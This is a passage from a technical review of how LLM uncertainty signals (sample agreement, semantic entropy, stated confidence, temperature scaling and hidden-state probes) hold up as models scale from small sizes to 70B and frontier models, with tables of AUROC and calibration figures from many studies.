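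The count also depends on the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results so they add up to one, which makes likely tokens more likely. The following table shows the effect for a question with two possible one-token answers, when the model assigns the wrong one a higher probability.

| Probability of the wrong answer | The same at temperature 0.5 | Chance that 15 samples agree on it, temperature 1 | Chance that 15 samples agree on it, temperature 0.5 |
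|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.941 | 4% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 21% | 83% |

At temperature 0.5, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 will usually appear completely certain of the wrong answer, because its samples will all agree. If larger models concentrate their probabilities more, more of their errors will be classified as self-consistent at a fixed temperature, even where sampling at a higher temperature would have shown some uncertainty.

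Larger models seem to vary less. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and found that the larger ones changed their answers less when the question was rephrased. It did not test random sampling, and the larger models were also more accurate, which would make their answers more stable anyway. The result is still a reason to doubt that one sampling temperature suits all sizes.

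Tan and colleagues followed earlier practice in sampling at a temperature of 0.5. In the tests by Kuhn and colleagues, semantic entropy had its best AUROC on TriviaQA at that temperature, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones too many wrong answers. Those tests used an OPT base model from 2022, and the best temperature may be different for an instruction-tuned 72B model. Raising the temperature would not necessarily improve detection, because correct answers would vary more too.

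Fifteen samples can also miss rare alternatives. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* shows that ten samples understate semantic entropy in models of 3.8B to 12B, compared with an estimate from 100 samples. It proposes a correction that uses the number of meanings that occur exactly once to estimate how many remain unseen. With n samples, k observed meanings and f meanings that occur once, one of its estimates is:

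number of meanings = kn / (n − f)

If seven of ten samples share one meaning and the other three each have their own, the estimate is 4 × 10 / 7, or about 5.7 meanings instead of the four observed. If all ten agree, no meaning appears only once, so the estimate stays at 1. The correction therefore changes nothing when all the samples agree, which is when semantic entropy fails.

Mistakes in the answer key are another possible source of self-consistent errors. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, the grader will mark a model wrong on those questions even if it gives the right answer every time. The number of these false errors would stay level or rise as models improve, which is the pattern Tan and colleagues found. They had people check 300 of the grader's decisions and found one disagreement, but that may show only that the grader applied the key correctly.

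*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, as AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. It measured how much their actions varied when they repeated a task. All four models were correct more often when their actions were more consistent. On the hardest tasks, this pattern reversed for three of them, and 52 of 61 consistent cases were marked wrong. But in about 30% of those 52, the agent had given a correct answer in a form that the marking scheme did not recognize. The rest were real errors, though a high error rate was to be expected because the researchers had defined hard tasks as those the models usually failed.

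Nakkiran and colleagues found that most base models are calibrated over meanings on short answers. When every sample from such a model agrees on an answer, that answer should almost always be right, so frequent self-consistent errors would be a sign of miscalibration. Tan and colleagues tested nine models, all instruction-tuned, so the number of self-consistent errors they found may partly reflect post-training. None of the nine was a reasoning model, and reasoning may concentrate errors further, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues.

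Both of their datasets also consist of short factual questions. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, applied semantic entropy to separate claims in long answers by Qwen3 models. The larger models appeared more certain of their false claims. Average entropy fell from 0.365 nats at 0.6B to 0.255 at 8B for false claims that began a run of them, and from 0.264 to 0.167 for those that directly followed another false claim. This trend matches the concern about larger models, but the measurements stop at 8B, and the drop hurts detection only if the entropy of true claims falls less.

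### Measurements at 70B and above

The most direct test is to measure AUROC in large models. Testoni and Calixto did this for semantic entropy in their medical exam study, and AUROC rose from 8B to 70B. Tao and colleagues tested agreement between samples only up to 32B, but AUROC also rose with model size.

These results also put an upper limit on s, the share of errors that were fully consistent. Since AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2, s can't exceed 2 × (1 − AUROC).

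| Models | AUROC, smaller | AUROC, larger | Highest possible s, smaller | Highest possible s, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, medical exams | 0.806 | 0.873 | 39% | 25% |
| Biomedical Llama 3, 8B and 70B, medical exams | 0.781 | 0.856 | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B, MMLU-Pro | 0.734 | 0.817 | 53% | 37% |

In Llama 3.1 70B, at least three quarters of the wrong answers came with some disagreement between the ten samples, and self-consistent errors made up at most 5.5% of all questions. These results give only upper limits on the share of self-consistent errors, so they don't show whether it rose or fell between the two sizes. They do rule out a share of 60% in the larger models on these questions.

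In the medical study, Testoni and Calixto made disagreement easier to find by shuffling the options before each sample and using a temperature of 1. A model that chose a wrong option because of its position would change its answer when the order changed. The result shows that sampling can still work well at 70B when the researcher introduces enough variation. It does not refute Tan and colleagues, because they used free-text questions and a temperature of 0.5.

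Seifi and colleagues found that model size made almost no difference to kernel language entropy on questions about images. Farquhar and colleagues also found stable results, so a general failure of sampling methods at 70B is unlikely, at least for questions with short answers.

As with stated confidence, differences between model families can be larger than any of these effects of size. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.84 for Qwen3 4B and 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B.

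*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why samples agree when the most common answer is wrong. It compares real samples with simulated ones that are independent of one another but favour certain wrong answers on each question, with preferences estimated from the model's other runs. If the simulated samples agree as much as the real ones, a stable preference for particular wrong answers is enough to explain the agreement.

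This explanation was enough for five open models of 9B to 122B parameters, on both graduate-level science questions and competition maths. They included Qwen3.5 models at 9B and 122B, so the explanation held over a more than thirteenfold increase in size. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement between samples on science but only 59% to 78% on maths. Zhang and colleagues warn that the GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, which may account for the gap. Across their data, agreement between samples predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.85.

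If a model consistently prefers one wrong answer, drawing more samples confirms that preference but doesn't reveal that the answer is wrong. Detecting the error requires information other than the samples.

### Looking beyond the samples

Ma and colleagues look for that information in the model's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Softmax keeps only the differences between the scores, so two tokens with logits of 10 and 8 get the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as tokens with logits of 4 and 2. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information matters because high logits can indicate that a model had more training on similar material.

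Semantic energy groups answers in the same way as semantic entropy but averages the logits of the chosen tokens. On questions where all samples agreed, its AUROC was 0.62 to 0.67 in Qwen3 8B and 0.59 to 0.66 in the 21B model, a modest gain over semantic entropy's 0.5 in both. The method requires access to logits, and the experiments did not include larger models.

Tan and colleagues obtained better results by bringing in a second model, which they call the verifier. The verifier generates nothing. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe converts its hidden state into an error score. They combine this score with that of an ordinary probe on the first model:

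score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the verifier

They chose the weight λ on separate validation data. The next table shows the AUROCs for self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ. A probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | λ | AUROC, verifier alone | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
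| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

All four verifiers helped, but the 3B models added only 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for the large ones. At each size, the verifier from the other family did slightly better. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, so the first model had no weight in the combined score. Much of the improvement apparently came from using a larger model that could answer more of the questions correctly.

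The main experiments used Qwen2.5 14B as the verifier for the 7B to 12B models, and Llama 3.1 70B for Qwen2.5 14B. The combined probe improved detection of self-consistent errors in every case, by 0.015 to 0.100. The largest gains came from probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The verifier reads each answer only once, which takes much less computation than drawing 10 or 20 more answers. However, the probes need labelled examples, and both models must be open.

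In all these main experiments, the verifier was larger than the model it checked. A larger verifier is easy to find for an 8B model, but someone running one of the largest models may have to use a smaller one. The results for the 3B verifiers suggest that a smaller verifier would help only a little, and Tan and colleagues did not test one on answers from a model of 70B or more.

A verifier of similar strength helps only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues are optimistic about this because Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. The figures are compatible because the 9.6% is a share of all the questions where Qwen made such errors, including those Llama got right. A stronger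 verifier can avoid many of the first model's mistakes because it answers more questions correctly. Two equally strong models are more likely to fail on the same questions, and when they do, they will often give the same wrong answer.

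## Does the confidence a model states transfer?

Researchers can ask any model, including a closed one, to state its confidence, but the model has to follow the requested format. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Jianru Shen asked eleven models for an answer letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. Ten used the exact format more than 96% of the time, but Llama 3.2 1B used it only 27.7% of the time.

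A hedging score doesn't require the model to state a number, but it depends on the second model that rates the wording. P(True) requires token probabilities. In one common version, the prompt offers (A) for correct and (B) for incorrect, and P(True) is the probability of A. Other tokens may get some of the probability, so A and B may not add up to 1. If A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.1, P(True) is 0.3, but dividing by their sum gives a normalized value of 0.75.

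### Fixed confidence and rising accuracy

Shen's models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, with 0.5B to 14B parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA. Median confidence lay between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets. Qwen2.5 covers the widest range of sizes:

| Qwen2.5 model | ARC: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
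|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

Calibration improved greatly with size, but mainly because accuracy rose closer to confidence, which was already high in the smallest models. Average confidence, estimated as before by adding ECE to accuracy, was between 0.83 and 0.98 in all ten cases and did not rise or fall steadily with size.

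If a model states a confidence of 0.9 for every answer and 60% of its answers are right, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy is 0.30. If a larger version still states 0.9 every time but gets 85% right, the gap is only 0.05. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, so the larger model's stated confidence is no better for finding its errors.

Gemma 3 12B came close to this case on ARC, with 89.2% accuracy, an ECE of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.509. The larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better, reaching an AUROC above 0.6 at 14B.

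Shen also tested whether a model could keep errors below 20% by answering only when its stated confidence was above some threshold and passing the other questions to a person. The threshold had to meet a statistical guarantee based on 200 questions with known answers. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified. Two were Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on ARC, where the models were accurate enough to answer more than 93% of the questions. Filtering by confidence mattered more in the third, the 14B model on TruthfulQA, which answered 43.6% of the questions and got 14.2% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% of the whole set.

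### A correction for one task can fail on another

Researchers can try to correct overconfidence with temperature scaling. For a stated confidence c and a temperature T, the corrected value is:

corrected confidence = σ(log(c / (1 − c)) / T), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A temperature of 1 leaves a stated confidence unchanged, and a higher one pulls it towards 0.5. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shen found that the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. These temperatures turn a stated confidence of 0.9 into 0.91 and 0.56, respectively.

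The ARC correction would therefore barely improve the same model's calibration on TruthfulQA, where the best temperature for that dataset cut ECE from 0.211 to 0.080. The TruthfulQA correction would make calibration worse on ARC, because it would lower a confidence of 0.9 to 0.56 on questions that the model gets right 88% of the time.

Temperature scaling cannot correct the overconfidence of some weak models, because it cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. A model that always states more than 0.5 but is right less than half the time therefore stays overconfident at any temperature. Eight of Shen's 22 combinations reached the upper limit of the temperature search. Platt scaling can cross 0.5 because it adds a constant inside the sigmoid. It cut the ECE of Gemma 3 1B on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030, while the best temperature only reduced it to 0.262.

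In the other 14 combinations, using a single temperature for all models and both question sets gave an average ECE of 0.157. Using a separate temperature for each question set only lowered it to 0.155, but using one for each model on each set lowered it to 0.072. Someone who replaces an 8B model with a 70B one will therefore probably need a new temperature, even if the questions stay the same.

### When smaller models appear to do better

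Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, report that smaller models often beat larger ones on verbalized confidence. They tested whether models could tell if a response obeyed an instruction, such as one to avoid certain words. GPT-4 wrote obedient responses, clearly wrong ones and ones with subtle errors, all of similar length, and every model rated the same responses. These are the AUROCs:

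| Model | Stated score, clear errors | Stated score, subtle errors | Normalized P(True), clear errors | Normalized P(True), subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 is the only family with two sizes, and its 13B model did better than its 7B model on three of the four measures and was 0.01 behind on the other. Mistral 7B beat Llama 2 13B on all four measures and Phi-3-mini beat it on three, but these models come from different developers. Smaller models therefore appear to have an advantage only when different families are compared. The results include no model larger than 13B.

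Rating GPT-4's responses is a different task from judging one's own answers, and the prompt asked for a quality score from 0 to 9 rather than a probability. When the four models rated their own responses, the stated score had an average AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53, which is at or barely above chance at every size. How well P(True) worked depended heavily on how the researchers computed it. Normalizing it raised its AUROC on clear errors by 0.09 to 0.18.

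The formatting artefact in Tao and colleagues' hedging scores also made some small models look good. Mistral 7B got only 26.3% of the questions right, yet its hedging had an AUROC of 0.760, higher than Llama 3.1 405B's 0.729.

The second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rated each response after the researchers had removed the stated number. It tended to rate badly formatted responses as very uncertain, and many of those responses were wrong.

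An invented example shows how this raises AUROC. A small model gives 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, none with a hedging word. Two of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones are badly formatted. The second model gives these a confidence of 0.3 and all others 0.9. The AUROC is 0.70, although the small model expressed no doubt. A larger model that also never hedges but always follows the format would have an AUROC of 0.5.

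Tao and colleagues tested Maverick as a judge on sentences in which a named person believes something to be "highly likely", "doubtful" and so on. It put the phrases in a sensible order, but the sentences were all well formed, so the test does not show how Maverick treats broken responses. Some of hedging's lead over the other signals in Llama 3.1 8B may come from the same artefact, so that lead is a poor reason to choose hedging for a much larger model.

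### Confidence that ignores difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured how stated confidence responds to difficulty. They told a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The model guessed the age at death and stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables gave the true probability.

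The researchers then measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope near 1 means stated confidence hardly changes as the task gets harder, and a slope near 0 means it falls about as much as accuracy does.

| Model | Average true probability | Average stated confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
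| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |

The 70B Llama model was only slightly more responsive to difficulty than the 8B one, and its calibration was worse. Even perfect guesses would have been right only 56.8% of the time on average, so the larger model had little room for the gains in accuracy that improve calibration elsewhere. The 70B model was also more confident than the 8B model, so "constant confidence" is only an approximation. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, both have 671B parameters, so size cannot explain the large difference between their slopes.

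Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. But on two easy question sets, one on science and one on reading, most models were underconfident, as happens when accuracy rises above a fixed confidence. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, so someone who had tested only that model would have wrongly predicted overconfidence in the larger ones.

### What happens at the frontier

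Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) provides the best-known calibration figures for frontier models. The exam has 2,500 very hard questions, and reviewers considered a question only if several frontier models had failed it. Low accuracy was therefore part of the design, and any model that always stated 90% would look badly calibrated. Scale AI takes the confidence each model states and computes a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does:

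RMS error = √(Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × (accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ))²)

A model's published accuracy and RMS error limit its average confidence, which can't exceed the sum of the two. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence also can't be lower than accuracy plus the square of the error, because no group's gap between confidence and accuracy is larger than 1. The next table applies these limits to Scale AI's figures of 18 February 2026, as given in a copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

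| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 0.50 | 71% to 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 56% to 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 0.49 | 56% to 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 0.67 | 69% to 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 0.83 | 75% to 89% |

Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400B parameters, fits the constant-confidence account well. On MMLU-Pro, Tao and colleagues measured its accuracy at 78.7% and its average confidence at about 92%. On Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy was 73 percentage points lower, but its average confidence was only 3 to 17 points lower. The prompts differed, so the comparison is approximate.

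Other frontier models do not fit this pattern. Scale AI's August 2025 list included two models with accuracies of about 20% and calibration errors of only 0.34 and 0.39. Their average confidence was therefore at most 54% and 58%, well below what Shen found in small models. Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, also reported much lower calibration errors for o3 and o4-mini than for their predecessors. However, all 21 models with accuracy below 10% on Scale AI's August list had calibration errors between 0.70 and 0.89.

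Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of these errors. According to the Wikipedia article, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the correct answer is marked wrong and looks overconfident.

A model can be overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another. Claude Opus 4.6 was overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam but underconfident on all four kinds of question in *ConfidenceBench*, where it used the whole range of confidence and generally stated higher confidence when it was right. On the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, or between 80% and 100%. A quarter of the benchmark's questions were unanswerable without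 special access, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. A model may learn to state low confidence on obviously unanswerable questions like these and still fail to flag its ordinary mistakes.

In every model family in ConfidenceBench, the larger model of a generation had a better Brier score. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so a better score does not show that the larger models stated their confidence more appropriately. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and Flash-Lite 0.367, but Pro was also the most accurate model in the study.

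Results on forecasting questions are also mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses questions from prediction markets, where people trade on future events. The models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 82%, while their accuracy ranged from 65% to 69%. Even on wrong forecasts, their average confidence was 69% to 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a confidence of at least 90% to only 20 forecasts, and 70% of those were right. GPT-5.2 did so for 104 forecasts, and the paper's table lists its accuracy on them as 33.7%. The paper's text contradicts that figure, giving error rates of 15% to 32% at this level of confidence.

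Some 2026 models still state nearly constant confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers. In the condition without buried evidence, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right, so an operator who accepted them all would have let through 21 wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and varied its confidence more.

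## Do probes on hidden states transfer?

A model that states 90% confidence in nearly every answer may still have hidden states that differ between its right and wrong answers. Researchers use probes to look for that difference, and Tan and colleagues found that probes also detect many self-consistent errors. A probe fitted to an 8B model won't work on a 70B one, but researchers can fit a new probe to the larger model and check whether the finding holds, as a few groups have done since 2025.

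### How a probe is built

1. The researcher chooses a layer and a token, often the last token of the question or of the answer.
2. The model answers a set of questions with known answers. For each question, the researcher records the hidden state at the chosen place and labels it by whether the answer was right.
3. The researcher fits a classifier to part of this data.
4. The researcher tests the classifier on questions that it was not fitted to, ideally from another dataset as well.

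The simplest classifier is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. p estimates the probability that the answer is right or the probability that it is wrong, depending on how the researcher sets the labels.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies this method to 444 programming tasks. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the task, before the model has written code, and is trained to predict whether the code will pass the task's tests. Each hidden state has 2,560 numbers, so the probe has far more weights than examples. A linear classifier with that many weights can usually separate right from wrong answers perfectly in its training data, even if the labels are random, so only its results on unseen tasks are informative.

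If long tasks are harder, a probe might also do well just by detecting the length of the prompt. The paper therefore includes a version that first removes from each of the 2,560 numbers whatever a linear regression can predict from prompt length.

Some researchers replace the linear classifier with a small neural network. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this detects individual hallucinated tokens better because linear probes miss nonlinear patterns.

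### Why a fitted probe stays with its model

A probe works only on hidden states of the length it was fitted to, but matching lengths is not enough for it to transfer. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) worked with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A probe fitted to one would run on the other, but its output would probably be meaningless, because nothing in training makes the thousandth number stand for the same thing in both models. If someone shuffled the numbers in a model's hidden states and rearranged the model's weights to match, the model would give exactly the same answers, but a probe fitted before the shuffle would apply its weights to the wrong numbers.

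Training the same kind of probe on a larger model takes more labelled data, because the larger model makes fewer mistakes for the probe to learn from. Suppose a probe needs 1,000 wrong answers. A researcher would have to label 2,500 answers from an 8B model that gets 60% of the questions right, but about 6,700 from a 70B model that gets 85% right. The probe for the 70B model also has twice as many weights to fit.

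### Intermediate layers at 8B and 70B

The clearest positive replication is of a method that trains no correctness probe. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) read the model's own answer probabilities from its intermediate layers. They used MMMLU, a version of the MMLU exam that people translated from English into 14 other languages.

A model normally applies its output matrix W only to the hidden state of the last layer. Zhou and colleagues applied it to every layer ℓ:

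p_ℓ = softmax(W · h_ℓ)

They then used the probability that each layer gave to the final layer's answer as the confidence. If the final layer's answer is B with a probability of 0.30 and layer 29 gives B a probability of 0.55, the answer is still B, but the confidence at layer 29 is 0.55.

Zhou and colleagues first tested models of 7B to 14B from eight families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final layer had an expected calibration error of 0.046 in English but averaged 0.231 in the other languages. Calibration in English improved up to the last layer, while in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier. They suggest that the final layer specializes in English output because most of the training was in English.

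They used this pattern in three ways. The first takes the confidence from the layer with the lowest average ECE across languages. The second averages the probabilities from all "good layers", meaning those with a lower ECE than the final layer. The third, called LACE, chooses the good layers separately for each language. All three need questions with known answers to choose the layers, but none changes the model or fits a classifier.

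The researchers then repeated the test on Llama 3.1 70B, with the same 15 languages and 15,000 questions.

| Confidence taken from | ECE, 8B | ECE, 70B | AUROC, 8B | AUROC, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.641 | 0.652 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.714 | 0.846 |
| Average of good layers | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.739 | 0.793 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.729 | 0.794 |

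Intermediate layers were better calibrated than the final layer at both 8B and 70B, by similar amounts, and the three methods ranked in the same order on ECE. The final layer was no better calibrated at 70B than at 8B. The AUROC ranking changed, with the best single layer going from the weakest of the three methods at 8B to the strongest at 70B.

The layer number did not carry over. At 8B, the researchers selected layer 29 of 32. For the 70B model, which has 80 layers, they list the good layers in five languages:

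| Language | Good layers in the 70B model |
|---|---|
| German | 72, 75–80 |
| Spanish | 72, 73, 75–80 |
| Portuguese | 71–73, 75–80 |
| French | 77–80 |
| Italian | 72, 77–80 |

Layer 29 is on none of these lists, so copying that layer number would not have lowered ECE below the final layer's in any of the five languages, and might have raised it. Across all 15 languages, choosing the right layer cut ECE by 0.072.

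Copying the relative depth would have worked better, but not reliably. Layer 29 of 32 corresponds to layer 72.5 of 80, and layer 72 is good in four of the five languages but layer 73 in only two. Counting from the end works best here. Layer 29 is three before the last, and the equivalent, layer 77, is good in all five languages. Five related languages in one model are too few to establish this as a rule. The layer numbers may also be off by one, since every list of good layers includes layer 80, the final layer, which cannot be better calibrated than itself.

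Choosing the layers again is safer and takes fairly little data. Zhou and colleagues chose layers using 1,000 labelled questions per language and compared them with the layers chosen using smaller samples. The overlap (shared layers divided by all layers in either set) was 0.88 with 500 questions but only 0.51 with 100.

The replication covers only one 70B model, from the same family as the 8B one, at 4-bit precision and on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also found the pattern in maths problems with a written chain of thought, but only at 8B.

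Part of the effect may also come from the answer format. In the 8B model, average confidence was 23% in Chinese and 24% in Japanese. When four probabilities add up to one, the highest is at least 25%, so the final layer must have given some probability to tokens other than the four answer letters. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to one might have fixed some of the underconfidence without changing the layer.

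### Trained probes at different sizes

Cohen and colleagues found that size has little effect when they trained linear probes on 16 datasets. Their probes classified an average of 67.4% of answers correctly in Llama 3.2 1B, 68.0% in Llama 3.2 3B and 68.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes did better on the 3B model for eight datasets and on the 8B model for the other eight. But Meta made the 3B model from the 8B one, so similar hidden states would not be surprising. Accuracy is also a poor measure for comparing sizes. If a small model gets nearly every question in a dataset wrong, a probe can score well by calling every answer wrong, unless the researcher balances the right and wrong answers.

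*ICR Probe* (2025) introduces a probe that tracks how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Its average AUROC was higher than that of SAPLMA, an older probe, by 0.038 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.039 in Qwen2.5 14B. The paper describes the probe's cues as "largely scale-invariant". The result suggests that the ranking of these two probes is stable, but the larger model is less than five times the size of the smaller one.

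The most detailed results at 70B are in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which uses a probe to detect fabricated names, dates and citations in models' long, factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not. The probe reads the hidden state of every token as the model writes it, so it can flag a fabricated name immediately. A name's score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

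Obeso and colleagues placed their probes 95% of the way through each model, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested a plain linear probe and one trained together with a LoRA adapter, which changes the model slightly to make errors easier to detect. The table compares both probes' AUROCs on these models with those of two measures that need no labelled training data.

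| Test set | Linear probe, 8B | Linear probe, 70B | LoRA probe, 8B | LoRA probe, 70B | Token entropy, 8B | Token entropy, 70B | Semantic entropy, 8B | Semantic entropy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.742 | 0.712 | 0.719 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.665 | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
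| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.948 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.938 | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.810 |
| MATH (maths solutions) | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.782 | 0.689 | 0.852 | 0.793 |

The linear probe did slightly better at 70B than at 8B on all four test sets, by 0.01 to 0.03, while token entropy and semantic entropy did worse on all four. This changed the ranking on two test sets. At 8B, token entropy beat the probe on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on MATH. At 70B, the probe was ahead by 0.106 on TriviaQA and 0.071 on MATH. Someone who tested only the 8B model might have decided that a probe was not worth the labelling effort for short answers.

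This is consistent with the concern that larger models repeat more of their errors, which would hurt measures based on disagreement but not necessarily probes. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Llama 3.3 was released later than Llama 3.1 and had different post-training. Within Llama 3.1, Testoni and Calixto found that semantic entropy worked better at 70B than at 8B.

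Even the best probe at 70B is not very reliable. On LongFact, with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported names, the LoRA probe caught 72% of fabricated names at 70B and 68% at 8B. In a text with 1,000 names, 100 of them fabricated, the 70B probe would flag 72 fabricated names and 90 supported ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

The labels are also imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test on Wikipedia passages with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged names. Labelling mistakes like these could hide a small difference between 8B and 70B.

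Two other studies suggest something similar but give less detail about specific model sizes. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on three model families between 7B and 70B. The probes read only the question, before the model began to answer, and predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that its probe's calibration improves linearly with model size. The paper seems to use "calibration" to mean how closely predicted success rates correlate with actual ones, which is not calibration in the strict sense.

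### Probes on new kinds of questions

A probe is much more useful if it works on questions unlike those in its training data. The evidence from small models is mixed. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, probes trained on one dataset were often close to chance on another, although those trained on one set of maths problems usually worked on other sets of maths problems. The weight vectors of probes trained on different datasets were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the probes relied on different signals.

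Liu and colleagues found much smaller losses in 7B and 8B models. Their probes were random forests, which combine many decision trees, trained on hidden states and token probabilities. When they trained on TriviaQA and tested on CoQA, or the reverse, AUROC was 0.01 to 0.04 lower than when they trained and tested on the same dataset. But a small loss can remove most of a probe's advantage over measures that need no labels. For Llama 3 8B on CoQA, the probe beat the best such measure by 0.053 when trained on CoQA, but by only 0.009 when trained on TriviaQA.

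The two studies' results differ partly because they used different measures. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy with a fixed cutoff. If all of a probe's scores are higher on a new dataset, the probe may classify every answer as wrong even though it still ranks the answers correctly. Accuracy would then fall towards chance while AUROC stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues also used a wider range of datasets, from trivia to programming.

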